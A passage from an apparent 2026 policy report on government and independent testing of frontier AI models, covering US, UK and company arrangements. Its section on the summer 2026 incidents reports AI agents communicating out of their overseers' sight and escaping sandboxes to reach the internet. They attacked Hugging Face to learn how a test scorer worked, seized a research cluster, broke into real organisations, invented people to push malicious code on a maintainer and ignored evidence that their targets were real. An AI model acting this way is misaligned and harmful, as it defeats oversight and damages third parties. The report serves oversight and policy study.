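The clause on release dates would be the hardest to get approved. The pandemic and shipping agreements aimed to increase supply or move it where it was needed, whereas this clause would keep products off the market. The Attorney General would have to explain why the government could not ask each developer separately to wait. The best answer is that a developer may refuse to wait while its rivals go ahead, much as car makers in 1941 feared losing customers. Even so, a developer that had not joined the agreement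 would be free to release its model during the delay.

Members could also leave when they were most needed. A developer that expected bad results could give notice on the first day and leave 15 days later, while UK AISI's deepest tests take several weeks. Requiring developers to finish any test already under way would help, but section 708 sets no penalty for breaking a promise under an agreement. The government could remove the developer from the agreement and end its protection, but that would matter little to a company that already wanted to leave.

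If officials began drafting an agreement only after the dangerous result, it would probably come too late. They would need at least ten days before their first meeting with companies, and FEMA took 14 weeks from announcing its public meeting to publishing its agreement. If the agreement and testing plan were already approved, the secretary could begin within a day or so. The government would also need to give developers a reason to sign in advance, because under FEMA's terms they would pay for the tests.

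### Proposals in Congress

No federal agency is publicly known to have proposed a section 708 agreement for AI testing. The debate in Washington has mostly been about new antitrust exemptions. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow frontier model development, and wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

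Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower measure that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the measure had gone into the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, described only an attempt to add it. The Senate failed in July to reach the majority required to begin debate on the defence bill, and had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

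Antitrust officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. OpenAI has said it needs no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the two to keep out competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share this concern.

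The officials are probably right about sharing test sets and warnings. A developer that lent its evaluators to a rival or agreed to delay a release could rely less on their assurances, because private plaintiffs and states could still sue. The Banks–Schiff proposal, as reported, covers only information sharing, so it would not clearly protect either action. A section 708 agreement could cover both without new legislation. The Attorney General's finding and the FTC's monitoring would also protect smaller competitors more than a broad exemption would.

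## What do AI developers now give government testers voluntarily?

No section 708 agreement for AI testing exists. Governments now test models under simpler arrangements, usually between one developer and one public body. Officials in Washington and London see many leading American models before release. Most of the terms of these arrangements are secret, so outsiders have to rely on announcements and press reports to work out what developers provide.

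### CAISI's agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what two parties intend without giving either a right to sue. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their release. In return, it planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

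NIST has not published either memorandum. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships continued under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new wording is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether testers gained or lost access.

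By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total includes tests before and after release, so it doesn't show how often officials could have warned a developer in time to change its plans.

NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards off, which implies that they sometimes don't. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. Classified testing matters most for weapons, because a government scientist may be unable to use a company's ordinary servers to ask a question about a pathogen or a warhead that would itself reveal sensitive information. NIST's announcement does not mention fine-tuning or copies of model weights, which testers would want if a model were stolen.

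CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump told federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. According to its NIST web page, it is responsible for making voluntary agreements and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

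CAISI has no publicly known power under these agreements to stop a release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported in May that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could influence how and when a model came out. The published terms also contain no general duty to tell CAISI when a test goes wrong. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October CAISI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, which include notifying the government.

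### The executive order of 2 June

The June order added a second way for developers to give the government access to their models, aimed at those with strong hacking abilities. Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it would hold back innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 in the draft.

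*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, then decides whether a model crosses that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

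A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with them to choose those partners. The early release is meant to let power companies, banks and other defenders use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers have it. Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, officials might have longer before the public release if only the partners have the model for a while.

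Thirty days include about 21 working days, which is roughly the time the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A prepared team could complete UK AISI's deepest kind of test in that time. But the order sets a maximum without a minimum, so a developer could offer only three days and still count as taking part.

The order is also narrower than CAISI's agreements, because its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could still test that model if the developer had an agreement with it.

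Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for AI models. This prevents the government from using the framework itself as a licence, but does not limit its powers under other laws. The order also says that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that felt officials had turned the framework into a licence could not sue under this clause alone.

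### How the framework works in practice

Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to it but the administration did not intend to publish it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

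Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. That makes some sense, because a 30-day head start is less useful once anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. But the exclusion leaves out models that could be just as dangerous, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

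Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This lets testers examine something near the final product, so their findings don't become outdated after another month of training. But it also means they find problems late, when the developer has already planned its launch and a delay is most disruptive. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months.

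A group of officials from several agencies runs the reviews. Submitted models reportedly stay in high-security environments that log all access, and company employees may have only limited use of them. If this limit applies to the developer's own engineers, the company would be unable to rely on the model internally while the government tests it. The limit could also exclude the people who best know how to elicit the model's full ability, unless the framework exempts them.

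### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

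The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the framework voluntary "in name only", because every developer had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The center is a left-leaning think tank and frequent Trump critic, but commentators on the right reached the same view. In June, before the framework existed, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary approval system.

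OpenAI's decision is the best evidence for this argument. The company had planned a wide release, changed the plan when officials asked, and waited for them to agree to the next step. The export controls are weaker evidence about testing, because Commerce could have imposed them on a dangerous model whether or not its developer had cooperated. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of a check on the president.

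This resembles the way Bernard Baruch dealt with the car makers in 1918, when holding a power in reserve achieved much of what an order would have. The approach is attractive in an emergency because a developer that fears losing its market will probably respond when the government calls. But threatening a model's release gives the government the most leverage over a developer that is about to launch, less over one that has already launched, and almost none over someone who has stolen a model.

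### Britain's access without a statute

UK AISI has no legal right to see any model, so its access depends on each developer's consent. This access grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers supported government testing of new models before release. The detailed terms of access are not public.

The access can be substantial. Nolan reported that in July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber classifiers switched off. In those tests, agents acted against real people and organisations.

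For example, UK AISI and its American counterpart each tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. Their joint report covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards, and compares the results with those of older models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The new Claude solved just over a third of the apprentice-level tasks in UK AISI's hacking challenges, somewhat more than the best older model. Testers also got past most of its built-in safeguards using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it was trained to refuse.

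The institutes published their report about four weeks after the release, too late to warn customers before they started using the model. The report said that the testers had worked with limited time and resources, and that a longer study might have reached further conclusions. Anthropic could have released the model whatever the testers found.

Conner says it is unclear whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to the most capable American models even if their developers still wanted to provide it. In 2024 the American institute had planned to work closely with the British one. In an emergency, it would be wasteful for the two to repeat each other's tests, or for UK AISI, one of the world's most experienced teams, to have no model to test.

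### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

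None of this gives government testers access to anything. The accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and doesn't specify who the auditors are or what they must test. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord's flexibility but says that it leaves the government's role unclear, including when officials can intervene and with what tools. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise. That could take years, and the commission would struggle to show that a company had broken commitments this general.

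The accord's signatories also differ from the companies that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not named in CAISI's 2024 and May 2026 announcements.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The report would be due around the start of February 2027. The accord was still voluntary in early December (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

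### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made commitments beyond those in the accord. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why embedded evaluators might find things that ordinary tests miss. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testers can't learn about those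 by questioning the model. Apollo has since become one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, so it stands to benefit from the idea. Its point about timing applies equally to the government's 30-day reviews.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, from the French technology site Clubic, six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague.

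The exclusions include customer data, legally privileged conversations and the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

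OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look at whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. They plan to publish two reports. OpenAI is giving them selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training, along with training data, monitoring systems and computing power.

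OpenAI restricts assessors' access to staff more than Anthropic does. Assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not already approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

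The terms also limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. On the published terms he is right, at least for now, because Apollo doesn't have an employee's access if it must ask permission before talking to most OpenAI staff.

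These evaluators do not work for a government. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish. But in an emergency, an embedded team would have a large head start because it would already have accounts on the company's systems and know whom to ask. Its contract would determine whether it could tell officials what it knew that same day. The people the government wanted to hire might also be busy already, since METR has staff in both companies' programmes.

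### The terms compared

The table shows what is publicly known. "Secret" means the parties have set terms but not published them, and "not known" means it is unclear whether they have set any.

| Arrangement | Who may test | What access | How long before release | Who sees the results | Can testers stop a release? | If the developer withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and experts from other agencies | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards; full terms secret | Secret | Officials and the developer; CAISI publishes some | No known power | Secret; no known penalty |
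| June order and August framework | Officials from several agencies | Closed models close to launch; full terms secret | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Officials; developers "as appropriate" | No, but the government has used other powers | No penalty in the order; framework secret |
| UK AISI | The institute | Varies by developer, sometimes with classifiers off; detailed terms secret | Varies; no public minimum | The institute and the developer; the institute publishes some | No | The institute loses access |
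| White House accord | An outside auditor whom the company chooses | Left to the company | No period set | The company's board committee | No | No penalty; possible FTC action |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR, with others on different terms | Close to that of in-house risk staff | Continuing access | The public, after narrow cuts | No known power | Not known |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, data and staff | During training and internal use | The public, after cuts, in Apollo's case | No known power | Not known |

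The June order's 30-day window is useful for a dangerous finding made before release, if the developer reports it. CAISI's access to released models is more useful for an incident already under way, but it is not public whether a developer must supply logs, staff or an exact copy of the model, or how quickly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings don't affect the developer's decisions. The same is true of the government's testers, who can tell a developer that its model is dangerous but can only ask it to wait under any of these arrangements.

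## What happened to voluntary testing during the AI incidents of summer 2026?

Voluntary testing arrangements came under pressure in July 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during cyber tests. Governments had more reason to want thorough testing, but testing had caused the incidents. Over the next three months, the developers shared some evidence within days, chose to stop some tests, and released other information much later.

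### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of problems that began during training. In May, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages, and some used it to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed some of this late that month. But when the same service failed on 5 July, the leaders who dealt with the failure did not know that agents were using it to communicate. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.

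By 8 July agents had set up a new message board. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden text as proof. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among those 198. OpenAI was trying to measure what the models could do, so it had left off many of the safeguards that its public models have.

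About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. They gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer would have accepted an answer many of them already had.

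Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. On 16 July it announced the attack and said it had contacted law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. By then, agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The staff linked the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

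### Breaches at Anthropic and UK AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, covering 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests involved. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

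In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

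UK AISI had its own incident a few days later, while comparing two simulated computer networks. It used seven models in 122 runs, with internet access open and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions outside the test's limits between 25 and 28 July. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

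Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Most of them were part of one long effort by one agent, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model would behave this way.

Faults in the tests contributed to the incidents at all three organisations. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that may have had no solution. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were out of bounds, and some of UK AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the task. A government that ordered a developer to produce tests quickly would risk more such faults.

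### Evidence that arrived quickly

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of tracing the attack to its own agents. Anthropic identified three affected organisations on 24 July, began notifying them three days later, and published three days after that. By then it had reached only two of them. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and they might never have found out without Anthropic's search.

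Outside investigators also got access quickly. On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, and a team of three started work in OpenAI's offices that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the team back twice in August, partly because the investigators had pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning, and had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

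The investigators also depended on OpenAI's computing power. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes), so three people could not read them in the time available. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading and used about $400,000 worth of free credits. OpenAI had to give them a version without cyber classifiers, which had been interfering with the work, and by the last visit it had raised their usage limit tenfold. A government team with a court order but no such help would have struggled to get through the evidence in six days.

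METR's access had serious limits, which it described. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The investigation covered the attack on another company but left out the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent a repeat, and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own cluster after 13 July. That takeover may matter more than the attack for judging whether OpenAI can contain its models. METR also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut off access to it after the incident.

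OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted a cut. METR was less sure about its own analysis, which it did with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

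METR had argued for much broader investigations than the one OpenAI allowed it to conduct. These would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

Anthropic was slower but offered more. It was in talks with METR by 30 July and announced a signed agreement on 9 September. The agreement gave METR eight weeks, which the two could extend, along with transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for staff to share confidential information.

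### Tests that stopped

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs that models had reached the internet. It soon restarted its own, but outside organisations had to wait longer to test unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that external cyber evaluations had resumed but did not say when. The halt to external evaluations may have lasted up to five and a half weeks, longer than the 30 days that President Trump's June order gives officials to examine a new model.

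Anthropic paused testing mainly because more tests could have caused more break-ins. It had relied largely on the set-up of the test environment to keep models off the internet, and that had failed without anyone noticing. During the pause, it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation, and searched recent transcripts for other faults. It found several misconfigurations, but none had led to a compromise outside the test environment.

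The trouble at UK AISI supports Anthropic's caution. It began two days after Anthropic's halt, while the institute was still running Mythos 5 with open internet access. Neither organisation's account explains why this testing continued. Anthropic may have stopped only its own evaluations at first, or the pause on outside testing may not have covered Mythos 5, since Anthropic said the pause applied to unreleased models and some partners already had access to Mythos 5.

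Government testers can also withdraw capacity. After the alert on 28 July, UK AISI ended all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. The institute said it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and had no real-time monitoring designed for these tests.

When Anthropic let outsiders resume testing, it asked for commitments from every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should keep the test environment off the internet by default, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor each run so that they can stop it. Before a test, they should check that its tasks can be solved and have the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision, ideally many times. Anthropic says it follows the same rules.

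These precautions are sensible, but they make emergency testing slower and perhaps less realistic. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its test because a capable attacker would have it. Anthropic will now consider internet access for tests of unreleased models case by case, depending on whether it and the tester can reliably stop a model that goes beyond the test's limits. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer therefore has a large say in how realistic a test of its model can be.

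Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused frontier-model runs that could execute code in its research clusters, which would include most hacking tests. In August it paused part of its training as well. It wanted to secure the environments first, and said the work had caused great cost and delay. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak, and asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The delays were presumably expensive, but outsiders had little evidence beyond OpenAI's word of how well it had used the time.

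In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the pause probably began on 20 September, since OpenAI said it resumed on 1 October after 11 days.

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Carrying on would therefore have been dangerous. But the exercise also showed that OpenAI could still run capable agents for a purpose it thought important enough. It is unclear whether government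 testers kept any access during the pause, or whether anyone asked for it.

### Information that came late

The most damaging delay was inside OpenAI. About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, its staff had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI later calculated that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had similar monitors in July but was not running them on these tests.

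Anthropic's first account was quick but incomplete. Its July search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August only because it was collecting records for METR. The transcripts recorded a fourth breach, committed in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the fourth breach on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

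Anthropic also changed its explanation of the breaches. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was not in one. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

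The July account also described it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. But when Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model usually kept attacking. A government that relied on the July account to judge whether these models were safe to use would have been too optimistic for about six weeks.

As OpenAI worked back through its records, it notified other organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It had notified more than 100 by 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Australia's government also learned only after a delay about an incident involving a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. During such a delay, the people responsible for the system cannot check it for damage.

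On 22 October, METR and Redwood published findings from a separate pilot review. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### What could an order have changed?

An order on 23 July to continue testing would probably have done harm. Anthropic did not yet know how many of its test environments were open to the internet, and officials were unlikely to know more. A more useful order would have allowed the halt but set terms for ending it, such as requiring Anthropic to let government testers back in when it restarted its own tests, or to host them on its isolated machines in the meantime. No order to a developer would have restored UK AISI's capacity, because the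 institute had shut it down itself.

The same goes for OpenAI's September pause. Eleven days is a short time to find and repair unknown flaws, and forcing the company to run ordinary evaluations during the pause would have exposed other people's computers to those flaws. A government with a right of access could instead have sent its own experts to watch the repairs and try to break out of the new environments. That would have addressed Neff's objection better than an order to resume.

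Compulsory powers would have made more difference to the investigations. Officials could have demanded the transcripts from after 13 July and the training data that might explain the agents' behaviour. They would not have needed OpenAI's permission to publish, although trade secrets law might still have limited what they could disclose. They are less likely to have started sooner. METR's team was at work nine days after OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, and a dispute over the scope of a subpoena could easily have taken longer.

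Late warnings are the clearest case for a legal duty to report, but a reporting deadline works only once a company knows what has happened. A deadline would not have helped Hugging Face between 13 and 20 July, because nobody at OpenAI had connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. It might have helped a great deal in late May if the law had required developers to report any agent that reached the internet without permission. The team that saw this happen would have had to tell somebody senior, and OpenAI might then have investigated more carefully before restarting its tests in July. This assumes the team would have recognised that the law covered what it had seen.

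The same distinction applies to the Medicare case. A duty to notify the portal's owner within a day or two would have helped Australia if the developer had already identified the portal and was deciding what to say, but would have helped little if it was still searching its records. OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules on escalation. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but nobody outside the company can enforce that rule.

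Legal powers might also have affected what the investigators felt able to write. METR depends on developers' goodwill, and said it was aware throughout that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that this concern had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

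## Are tests reliable when the developer chooses to cooperate?

Testing that relies on a developer's cooperation can fail a government in two ways. In a failure of supply, the developer may skip the test, run it late, or show outside testers only part of what they need. In a failure of validity, the testers do everything they planned but still reach the wrong answer. Most of the problems in the summer of 2026 were failures of supply, including Anthropic's halt to external evaluations in July. Replacing a voluntary agreement with a legal order can make a company run a test, but it doesn't ensure that the result is correct.

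### The record on voluntary promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments, and protect their model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

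The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple, which joined a year after the first group, scored 13. The developers that matter most to a government in an emergency did better than the rest, but even they did not fully meet the commitments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-team tests had covered every area of risk in the commitments. Only these two scored for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which they reached 13 months after making the commitments.

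The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 hardly build models of their own, and Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time. The paper gives the average score as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but its individual scores fit only the lower figure.

The study shows that, about a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider reading the companies' own documents could confirm only about half of what they had promised. An unconfirmed promise was not necessarily broken, because the companies had promised to publish only some of the relevant information, and a developer with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it.

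Lateness is easier to document. Pistillo and Stix note that OpenAI made GPT-4o available in May 2024 but did not publish its system card, the report on the model's risks and tests, until 8 August. The voluntary frameworks of the time asked for such information, but none required it before release. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for the most serious risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

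Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it had kept them. Both positions were arguable because companies had agreed in Seoul to be transparent but had not agreed to a deadline.

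UK AISI also had trouble getting access to models early on. In April 2024, nearly six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that Google DeepMind appeared to be the only leading developer that had given the institute any access to a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Within about two months Anthropic had given the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and by 2026 UK AISI was testing models with classifiers switched off. The early problems are therefore poor evidence about access today, but they suggest that a government with only a public promise, and no working arrangements behind it, could wait months for its first test.

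### Anthropic's pause pledge

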